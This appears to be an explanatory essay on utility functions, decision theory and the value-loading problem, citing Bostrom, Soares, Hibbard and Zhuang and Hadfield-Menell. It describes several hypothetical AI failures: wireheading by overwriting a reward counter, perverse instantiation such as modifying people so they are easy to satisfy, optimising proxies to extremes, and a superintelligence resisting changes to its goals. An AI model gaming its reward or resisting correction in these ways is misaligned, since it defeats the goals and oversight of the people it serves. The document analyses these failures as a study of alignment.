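# Why Utility Functions Cannot Be Written Out in Full, and How an Agent Can Average over Candidates Instead

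## What a utility function is and what an agent does with it

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that selects among actions, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose. Designers of artificial agents also use them as goals, giving the agent a function and having it look for actions that lead to outcomes with high numbers.

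An agent that searches widely for actions with high utility needs a utility function that is right for every outcome its search may reach, and for most things people care about, nobody seems able to write such a function down. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed that the designer instead give the agent many candidate utility functions. The agent then maximises their average, weighting each candidate by its confidence that the candidate is the right one.

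### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, including the history that leads there, so winning a race honestly and winning it by cheating are different outcomes. Agents rarely pick an outcome directly. They pick an act, and which outcome it produces depends on facts outside their control. To an agent that does not know those facts, each act amounts to a gamble (also called a "lottery"), which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has preferences over gambles. Given any two, it may prefer either one or be indifferent between them.

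The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all outcomes, and P(outcome | act) is the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act. According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without one has utility 10.

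| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead. The order of the outcomes is the same, with dry with free hands still best and wet still worst. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine choices under uncertainty. A utility function also has to get the sizes of the gaps between the numbers right.

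### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

We can measure the gaps by asking which gambles an agent would accept, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with someone who likes holidays in Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. We offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

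The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned this procedure into a theorem in 1944. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes a second gamble at least as much as a first, and a third at least as much as the second, it likes the third at least as much as the first.
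- Continuity: for any three gambles ranked worst, middle and best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: if the agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, mixing both with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all gambles on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

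The core of the proof is the holiday procedure. It assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each intermediate outcome and some gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p, and this p is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing every outcome inside a larger gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble. The result is a gamble between only the best and worst outcomes, and its overall chance of the best outcome equals the larger gamble's expected utility. An agent that prefers a higher chance of the best outcome therefore prefers higher expected utility.

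Philosophers dispute whether rational agents must obey the axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which an agent whose preferences run in a circle pays a little for each of a series of trades and ends up with what it started with, but less money. Completeness is harder to defend. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, where it is unclear whether anyone should have to rank the options. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from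 both options, so by independence the preference should not flip. A later article in the encyclopedia, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

These disputes matter less to someone designing an agent than to someone studying people. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that completeness and transitivity over outcomes are enough to give a utility function, which a designer can extend to gambles by taking expectations. Continuity and independence then hold. But the designer must choose the size of the gaps between utilities as well as their order, and the umbrella case shows that those gaps can determine what the agent does.

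The theorem does not fix the function's unit or its zero. Replacing every utility U with a × U + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, changes a gamble's expected utility from EU to a × EU + b, because the gamble's probabilities add up to 1. Every comparison between gambles stays the same. The holiday-maker's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5, which are the same values multiplied by 4 and increased by 1. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zeros but agree on which of two days was hotter. Mathematicians say that the function is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

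A utility of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and it can't be compared with a 3 from another agent's function. Two people may both assign Bangkok 0.75 even though one would be thrilled with Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option. Adding or averaging utilities from different functions makes no sense until they are put on a common scale.

### Describing an agent and giving it a goal

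The theorem derives a utility function from preferences. An economist who uses it this way observes or assumes how someone chooses, then finds numbers that fit. Those numbers need not correspond to anything in the person's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by several philosophers that an agent who can be represented as having a utility function does not necessarily have one, since other representations fit the same preferences. If the economist gets a number wrong, the description is wrong, but the person's choices don't change.

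A designer works in the opposite direction, writing the function first as part of the program, and the agent's preferences follow from it. Hibbard gives the example of a police robot that sees a gunman aim at a victim. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes, and Hibbard assigns each a value between 0 (both dead) and 1 (both unhurt). With his assumed probabilities, shooting at the gunman has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the robot shoots. An error in one of the assigned values can directly change the agent's behaviour. The most likely result of shooting is a dead gunman and an unhurt victim, which Hibbard values at 0.8. If he had entered 0.2 instead, shooting would have had an expected value of 0.344 and the robot would have held its fire.

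Most agents act more than once, and Hibbard's general scheme covers this by treating whole histories as outcomes. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far, a an action it could take next, and o an observation that might follow. The value of being at h, and the value of taking action a there, are then:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × max v(ha), with the maximum taken over all actions a

v(ha) = Σ P(o | ha) × v(hao), with the sum taken over all observations o

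Here u is the utility function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent alternates between the two formulas, as a chess program searches through its own moves and the opponent's replies, and takes the action with the highest v(ha). At every step of this look-ahead, it applies u to histories that have not happened and that its designers may never have imagined.

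An explicit utility function is one that designers have written out in full, as a table or a formula, before the agent acts. The theorem guarantees that coherent preferences have some utility function but does not supply it, so the theorem has little to do with why writing one is difficult. *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, uses "ambitious value learning" to mean the aim of having an AI learn the correct utility function.

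### Credence and Bayes' rule

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their gambles as given. Outside casinos, an agent usually has to rely on its own degrees of belief, or credences, which run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a richer set of axioms determines an agent's credences as well as its utilities. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize evidently thinks heads is more likely, and a full enough set of such choices determines a single set of probabilities.

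Credences should change as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The walker, whose credence in rain is 0.6, sees a clear sky at breakfast. The sky is clear on 20% of mornings before a wet walk and on 60% of mornings before a dry one. The probability of a clear sky followed by rain is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and that of a clear sky followed by no rain is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The new credence in rain is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or one third. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 10 × 2/3, about 6.7, against 5 for taking it. The evidence has changed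 the walker's choice without changing the utilities. An agent of the kind Dewey proposed also holds credences about which utility function is the right one, so evidence can change what it pursues.

### Reward and utility

Much research on artificial agents uses reward instead of utility. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the agent receives a number at each step and learns to act so that the total is as large as possible. Hibbard cites a DeepMind system that learned to play seven Atari video games in this way, with the game score as its reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the "reward hypothesis" as one of the field's dogmas. This is the claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal.

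A reward is a signal that the agent receives from its environment, whereas a utility is the value of the outcome itself, whatever signals the agent receives. For example, a program could score 10,000 points by playing a game well, or it could set its score to 10,000 by overwriting the memory cell that stores it. The reward is the same in both histories, but a utility function over histories can give the first a high number and the second a low one.

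Formally, total reward is a utility function, but it depends only on the reward signal. An agent that maximises it has no reason to avoid tampering with the signal if tampering is possible and increases total reward. Researchers call this "wireheading", and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites it as a reason to consider advanced agents whose utility functions assign value to states of affairs.

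### A goal that can be written out in full

A designer can write out the whole utility function for tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a line wins. For a program that plays one side, the designer can assign utility 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss.

Even here, someone has to choose the middle number, the value of a draw. At 0.5, the program is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing, so it will choose a certain draw over a line of play that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. At 0.3, it would take the risk. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament would want a much higher value.

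Once the designer has chosen the three numbers, little work remains. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, many of which never occur in a legal game. A few instructions are enough to check whether a player has filled any of the eight possible lines, and no position is a borderline case of winning.

The last advantage is that the utility function can ignore the rest of the world without leaving out anything important, because the program can only mark squares and people only want a good result from it. This depends on the program's powers as much as on the game. Hibbard describes a chess machine that has an equally clear goal, to win, but can also act beyond the board. When it faces a rival that may beat it, the machine may calculate that the solution is to smash the rival.

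## Why values cannot be listed case by case or defined in code

A designer can write out a utility function for tic-tac-toe because the game has few positions and a program can check each one with a few instructions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that most other domains have too many outcomes for a designer to list each one with a number, so the designer needs a formula. He adds that the formula must define words such as "happiness" in the basic operations of a programming language, which is far harder than it looks. Bostrom uses this argument to introduce what he calls the value-loading problem, the problem of getting a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal, for its own sake.

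### Counting the outcomes

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions, so a designer who spent ten seconds on each could assign values to all of them in about fifteen hours. John Tromp and Peter Österlund estimate that chess has roughly 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Even a machine that wrote down a billion values a second would need far longer than the age of the universe (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years) to cover them all. It would take more than 10²⁸ years.

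Those figures count only positions, but an outcome also includes the history that leads to it, and players can reach the same position by many routes. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. He assumed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, and 40 pairs in a typical game, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰.

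| | Legal positions | Complete games |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 255,168 |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | about 10¹²⁰ |

The designer of a household robot might describe the state of a house very crudely, ignoring the people in it and recording only whether each of 300 objects is intact or broken at the end of the day. Each added object doubles the number of possible outcomes, so 300 objects give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom per outcome would need the atoms of twenty billion universes. A daily record of the same objects over ten days has (2³⁰⁰)¹⁰ = 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10⁹⁰³.

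Bostrom concludes that in any domain much more complicated than tic-tac-toe, a designer cannot specify an agent's goals with a lookup table that lists every case. The designer needs a rule that assigns a number to any outcome.

Programmers would have to fill in the whole table even though the agent can't go through all the outcomes either. A chess program, for example, examines only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, but its programmers can't tell in advance which ones, so they would need a complete table to be sure of covering them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the agent's limits to argue against the idea of an unstoppable maximiser. It argues that an agent bent on making paperclips could never finish listing the obstacles to its plan, let alone the strategies for removing each obstacle and the interactions among those strategies. This seems right about exhaustive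 planning, and Bostrom himself grants that the outcomes are too numerous for an exact calculation of expected utility.

A utility function can be short even when it covers a huge number of states. The rule "one point for each intact object" covers all 2³⁰⁰ states of the house in one line. The rules of chess, including the definition of checkmate, fit on a few pages, but finding the moves that lead to checkmate is much harder than writing down the rules. The American Mathematical Society notes in *Looking ahead* that a program can settle any game certain to end in a finite number of moves, but it might take a very long time. Bostrom sets this difficulty aside by supposing that someone has already built a machine that approximates expected utility well. He then asks how a programmer could write down the utility function for it to use.

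### Defining the terms

A tic-tac-toe program can store the board as nine numbers, with 0 for an empty square, 1 for the program's own mark and 2 for the opponent's. "The program has won" then means that at least one of the board's eight lines contains three 1s. The computer can compare numbers directly, so nothing in the definition needs further explanation.

Bostrom considers a programmer who wants the agent to promote happiness instead. The utility function should give each possible world a number in proportion to the happiness in it. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. One of Bostrom's sample definitions is "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature". This may help a human reader, who already knows roughly what enjoyment and human nature are, but it leaves the programmer with several undefined terms instead of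 one. Further paraphrases don't help, because the definitions have to end in what Bostrom calls primitives, such as mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. He expects similar trouble with justice, freedom, democracy or ecological balance.

A programmer could define happiness as a number a machine can measure, such as how many smiling faces are in view of a camera. But that number is not the same as happiness, and an agent that maximises it may produce outcomes nobody wanted.

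*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that the concepts people care about are hard to capture formally because they depend on abstractions that are hard to ground in fundamental physics. A complete physical description of a room would give the position of every particle in it, but would not identify which particles make up a person or whether that person is content or miserable. Even a chair is hard to define in physical terms. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that many arrangements of particles would result in a chair that seems exactly the same to us. A definition of "chair" has to cover all of them and exclude everything else.

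The problem extends beyond moral vocabulary. In an earlier paper, *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Petersen considers the goal of maximising the number of paperclips, a stock example of a simple and inhuman aim. It is unclear whether paperclips include staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long that could not hold any paper, clips that would snap at the first use, or clips inside a computer simulation. A person buying stationery can ignore such cases, but they determine what an agent makes if it is trying to make as many paperclips as possible. Showing the agent a sample and asking for more things like it would still leave "like" to be defined, since two objects can resemble each other in their history or in the dust on their surfaces.

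Bostrom allows that writing out the whole function might work in some cases, such as for someone who wants an AI to calculate the digits of pi, which a short program can define exactly. But that person must not care about any other consequence of the calculation, including whatever the agent does to obtain more computers.

Bostrom uses vision to explain why people underestimate the difficulty of specifying human values. Finding the pepper jar in a kitchen feels effortless, although billions of neurons are turning noisy signals from the retina into a three-dimensional scene. He thinks human values have a similar hidden complexity, so a wish that feels simple may be very long when spelled out.

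Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, uses the comparison with computer vision to argue against Bostrom in a reply that *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes. Computer vision is a central problem of AI, and Bostrom assumes that someone will solve it on the way to superintelligence, so Davis asks why ethics should be any harder. Bostrom's point about memory registers reminds Davis of arguments from the 1960s that a machine that merely manipulates registers could never be intelligent. Davis also notes that Bostrom credits a superintelligence with great skill at manipulating people, which it could hardly have without a good understanding of what they consider moral. He suggests choosing a set of admirable people who are now dead and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

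Davis makes a good case that a very capable system would understand moral terms. His proposal still isn't an explicit utility function, because it relies on the AI's own knowledge to work out what those people would have disapproved of. He accepts this, and says the instruction would be useless unless the AI already had a very powerful understanding. Bostrom worries partly about timing, because an agent may be unable to represent a human value while it is unintelligent and may resist attempts to change its goals once it is superintelligent. Language models have since made it a practical question how far learned concepts can replace written definitions, but the definitions are no easier to write by hand.

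### Splitting outcomes into attributes

Decision analysts, who advise governments and companies on large decisions, have long had a way to avoid the table. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) under the name multi-attribute utility theory. An attribute is one measurable aspect of an outcome. Their study of airport development in Mexico City used six, among them cost, safety, noise and travel time to the airport. The analyst finds a separate utility function for each attribute and then combines them. In the simplest case the combination is a weighted sum:

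U(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, and uᵢ is the utility function for that attribute, running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The weight kᵢ is positive and reflects how much it matters to move attribute i from its worst level to its best. The weights add up to 1.

The additive form takes far less work to specify than a full table. With ten attributes at ten levels each, a full table has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) entries, while the additive form needs 110 numbers (ten lists of ten values, plus ten weights). For the 300 household objects, it needs 300 weights instead of 2³⁰⁰ entries.

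The additive form is correct only if the attributes are additively independent. This means that the person's preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities of the levels of each attribute taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. Take a job with either high or low pay and either long or short holidays. One coin toss leads to high pay with long holidays or to low pay with short ones. Another leads to high pay with short holidays or to low pay with long ones. Both tosses give an even chance of high pay and an even chance of long holidays, so under additive independence the person must be indifferent between them. Their expected utilities are then equal, and multiplying both by two gives:

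U(high, long) + U(low, short) = U(high, short) + U(low, long)

If we set the utility of the worst job, U(low, short), to 0, the utility of the best job is the sum of the utilities of its two improvements, which is the additive form. Someone who prefers the second toss, because it rules out the worst job, does not have an additive utility function.

Additive independence fails for the walker with the umbrella. The two attributes are the weather and whether the walker carries an umbrella. Carrying it in the rain has utility 5 and leaving it at home on a dry day has utility 10, for a total of 15. Leaving it at home in the rain has utility 0 and carrying it on a dry day has utility 5, for a total of 5. Additive independence would make the two totals equal. No choice of weights can fix this, because an umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance on a dry day.

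An analyst would choose different attributes. If being dry is worth 10, having free hands is worth 5, and we subtract 5 from the total, we get the original utilities of 5, 10 and 0. Much of the skill in decision analysis is in finding attributes that don't interact. Petersen points out a limit on how far a designer can leave this job to the agent. Any agent must reduce the world to its relevant aspects, but which aspects are relevant depends on the agent's goals, and those are what the designer is trying to specify.

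The theory also has formulas for attributes that do interact. Suppose either of a village's two wells can supply most of the water it needs, so one working well has utility 0.9 and two have utility 1. If u₁ and u₂ are 1 for a working well and 0 for a dry one, the formula 0.9u₁ + 0.9u₂ − 0.8u₁u₂ gives the right value in every case, with the last term correcting for the overlap. But a formula with a separate constant for every possible combination of n attributes needs 2ⁿ − 1 constants. That is a manageable 1,023 for ten attributes, but about 10⁹⁰ again for the 300 objects. A multiplicative form needs only one extra constant, but it requires another independence condition.

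Multi-attribute utility theory thus answers the counting argument well when there are few interactions between attributes. It helps much less with defining the attributes. "Safety" and "noise" were usable in Mexico City because people measured or estimated them, and officials who understood the words compared a limited number of plans. A designer who lists happiness as one of ten attributes has fewer weights to find but still has to define happiness.

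### The parallel with contracts

Economists met a similar problem in contracts between people. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance that might affect the deal. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee every circumstance, drafting clauses takes time and money, and a court could not verify some of the facts the clauses would mention. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose treating the reward that a designer gives an AI system as an incomplete contract.

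Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone then puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over if that is the quickest way through. A human worker paid by the box would probably walk around it, although the worker's contract doesn't mention vases either. They attribute the difference to law, custom and common sense, which add terms to a human contract that the parties never wrote down. The worker knows that an employer or a court would read those terms into the agreement.

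The comparison independently supports Bostrom's conclusion, since lawyers have not managed to write complete contracts despite strong incentives and centuries of practice. It also makes that conclusion less alarming, because most of the world's trade runs on incomplete agreements. A gap in a specification does not have to be fatal if something else fills it, but a machine's designers would have to build whatever fills it.

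### Whether a compact formula exists

Petersen writes that explicit utility functions are "impossible for all but the very simplest of goals". The counting argument proves this for exhaustive tables, but there is no such proof for formulas. Bostrom himself writes that coding a complete representation of human values by hand "appears to be hopelessly out of reach", which is a judgement about difficulty.

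Some utility functions have no compact formula. There are 2^(2³⁰⁰) ways to label each of the 2³⁰⁰ states of the house as acceptable or unacceptable, but at most 2ᴸ programs that are exactly L bits long. Nearly all labellings therefore need a program about as long as the full table of labels. If people's values were as patternless as a labelling picked at random, no compact formula for them would exist.

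A person's judgements have more pattern than that, because they come from a brain with perhaps 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ connections between its cells. If the brain works by physical processes that a computer can simulate, then a full description of it and a program to simulate it would yield the person's judgement of any outcome. This description would be vastly smaller than a table with 10⁹⁰ entries. Nobody can produce one today, and it would reproduce the person's mistakes along with their values. Still, it suggests that some formula for one person's judgements exists, and that the difficulty is in finding it.

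People disagree about how long a full description of human values would be. Bostrom thinks that an adult's final goals contain more information than the human genome could hold, because people acquire much of the content from experience. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure that value must be complex. *Superintelligence 20* reports that he connects the belief in complexity with anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think, and observes that most academic philosophers reject anti-realism. One commenter on the post defends the intuition behind Ord's doubt by pointing to physics, where a few principles turned out to explain a great deal. Another replies that history, geography and zoology have not become simple in the same way, and that morality might resemble them.

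Even if the true moral theory were simple, a programmer would still have to translate it into code. Classical utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise the balance of pleasure over pain, can be stated in one sentence. But Bostrom points out that the programmer would have to specify how to recognise pleasure and pain, and doing that reliably might require solving long-standing problems in the philosophy of mind.

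## Why short formulas and patches select the wrong outcomes

A designer who can't write out a complete utility function might settle for a short formula that tracks what people value, such as a count of happy faces. The formula could agree with people's judgement of every outcome anyone has experienced and still fail. An agent that maximises the formula picks the highest-scoring outcome it can bring about, which may look nothing like the cases the designer had in mind.

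### Goals that fit familiar cases

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) examines two short goals that other researchers had proposed for advanced AI. The first is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 suggestion that an agent would be curious and creative if its goal were to keep finding new ways to compress its observations. Compressing data means finding a pattern that allows a shorter description, as an astronomer does by replacing a table of planetary positions with a law of motion. Schmidhuber's agent would look for experiences whose patterns it doesn't yet know but can learn quickly.

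Soares objects that such an agent has an easier option than doing science. It could build a device that encrypts very regular data, watch the output for a long time, and then have the device reveal the key. The output looks random until the key appears, and then the agent can compress all of it. The agent could repeat this with as many devices as it had materials for, without discovering anything about nature.

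The second goal comes from an early proposal by Hibbard, made in 2001. He suggested training a simple system to recognise positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent machine that acts to produce as many of those emotions as possible. Soares expects this machine to make huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser.

To explain why, he imagines sorting outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly everything people have experienced lies in one small region, where the objects are about two metres tall and have moral worth because they are people. Within that region, more happy-looking objects means more happy people. But a figure two millimetres tall takes a billionth of the material of a two-metre figure with the same proportions,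 so far more of them can be made. Because Hibbard's goal contains only the count, it ranks outcomes full of these tiny objects highest, even though they have no moral worth.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard disagreed. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes his reply that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human observer, which tiny pictures would not fool. Soares writes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw, but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admits a different error, which is that the machine would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily. A perfect recogniser would not prevent this, because the modified people really would be satisfied.

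Bostrom calls such results "perverse instantiation": the agent achieves the goal as written, but in a way its designers did not intend. Soares stresses that the agent has not misinterpreted anything, because the goal contains no information about the other things that matter.

Moral theories that fit into one sentence have the same problem. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* imagines an extremely powerful genie that enforces one moral theory literally throughout the universe. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. A genie told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. A genie told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that would be easier than satisfying their present desires, which are inconsistent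 within each person and conflict between people.

These are thought experiments, and nobody can say exactly what such an agent would do. But the formula fails if any bad outcome within the agent's reach scores higher than all the good ones, whether or not it is an outcome that Soares or anyone else has described.

### Leaving out a variable

Soares quotes a more general observation that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2014. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

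A household budget shows how this happens. An agent divides 10 units of money between home improvements, x, and savings, y, so x + y can be at most 10. The household's actual utility is:

U = 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ

Having no improvements and no savings gives a utility of 0, and each extra unit of either is worth half as much as the one before. But the designer forgot savings and told the agent to maximise x.

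| Improvements (the agent's score) | Savings | Household's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the household starts with 1 unit of improvements, the agent's score and the household's utility rise together until x reaches 5. A designer who tested the formula only in that range would see no problem. Beyond 5, utility falls, but the agent continues to x = 10, which leaves no savings. The formula doesn't penalize savings, but the agent's score rises with each unit it moves from savings to improvements.

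Soares compares this with linear programming, in which both the objective and the limits are linear. If such a problem has a best solution, it has one at a corner of the region of possible solutions. The possible budgets form a triangle, and maximising x leads to the corner where x is 10 and y is 0. Soares presents the extension to other problems as an intuition rather than a theorem. It doesn't always hold, since the household's own utility function has its maximum halfway along an edge. Omitted variables go to extremes when they compete with the included ones for something scarce. If savings had come out of a separate account, the agent would have had no reason to touch them.

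A designer may also fail to notice that a variable exists. In an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), which Soares describes, a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs) had to produce a circuit that oscillates. This simple search found a solution that its designers had never considered, a circuit that used the printed tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In an abstract model of the board, with only the features that the researchers thought relevant, the algorithm would have had to find a real oscillator.

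### When an omission becomes arbitrarily costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how bad such an omission can be. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up more of what is available. The person gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go, or increases it without limit.

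Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the sum of the attributes' squares can be at most 100. The system maximizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. It starts with high diversity and well-being, so utility at first rises as the system improves the other two, then levels off and falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, compared with 20 when all four are equal. They find that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

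The theorem needs two conditions. First, for every number u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually lowers the person's utility to or below any level you choose. This holds for every proxy that increases continuously in the attributes it includes, and for every method of optimisation.

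The proof starts with the set of possible states whose utility is at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot could slightly reduce an omitted attribute and use the resources this frees to increase an included one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. Because the robot keeps pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value, it eventually passes the highest score in the set, and utility falls below u.

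The household meets the first condition because improvements and savings both have diminishing returns. It meets the second only if it can borrow, so that savings can become negative. With improvements at 15 and savings at −5, utility is about −30. With improvements at 20 and savings at −10, the agent's score is double its earlier maximum of 10, but utility is about −1,022, and it keeps falling as long as lenders let the household borrow more.

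The conclusion changes when an assumption fails:

- If the household's utility were simply x + y, the set would not be compact. The agent could borrow and spend forever while utility stayed at 10.
- If nobody will lend to the household, savings stop at zero and utility stops at 1.00. That is worse than the starting point of 1.50, but the damage is limited.
- If the robot can't affect the omitted attributes, the person can use the true utility function with those attributes held at their current levels as the proxy. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility.
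- If the person can change the proxy or switch the robot off, the decline is no longer inevitable. But a robot that may destroy an omitted attribute for almost no gain can do harm at once, so the best guarantee is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot is efficient, so it gives up an omitted attribute only to increase an included one. The person tells the robot to work on the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and updates the list before the world has changed much. In the household example, the robot increases improvements from 1 to 5 and then stops, because another unit of savings is then worth as much as another unit of improvements.

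These remedies are hard to apply when nobody knows what the formula omits. To tell the agent to stop at 5, the household has to compare improvements with savings, which it can't do if it has forgotten savings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge a similar difficulty with keeping the omitted attributes constant, since there may be many of them and the designer may not know what they are.

### Forbidding the bad routes

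Forbidding a bad outcome is the obvious response, but it can lead to another bad outcome, as Soares illustrates with Hibbard's machine. If the machine would build animatronic figures, the designer can require that the emotions come from actual people. The machine might then drug people, and if the designer forbids drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Each rule blocks one way to get a high count, but the machine still searches for the highest count it can get.

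Prohibiting some options doesn't change how the agent ranks the rest, so it picks the highest-scoring option that remains. If a million bad plans score higher than the best acceptable one, the designer has to rule out all of them, either one by one or with a description that covers them. Writing that description means saying what makes the plans bad, which is the task the short formula was supposed to avoid.

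Patches can still help when the designer knows which variable is missing. If the household adds a rule that savings may not fall below 1, the agent will leave exactly 1, and utility will be 1.50 instead of 1.00. But if the household also cares about food, which neither the formula nor the rule covers, the agent will keep 1 unit in savings and spend nothing on food.

Hibbard's later design addresses the error he had admitted. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* has the agent judge future outcomes by the values people hold now, because it would otherwise change those values to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard also keeps the list of people whose values count fixed, because the agent could otherwise create new people who are easy to please. Both changes address why the agent would choose the bad outcomes, which is better than forbidding particular methods. Still, Hibbard had to think of each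 way the agent could alter its own standard of success.

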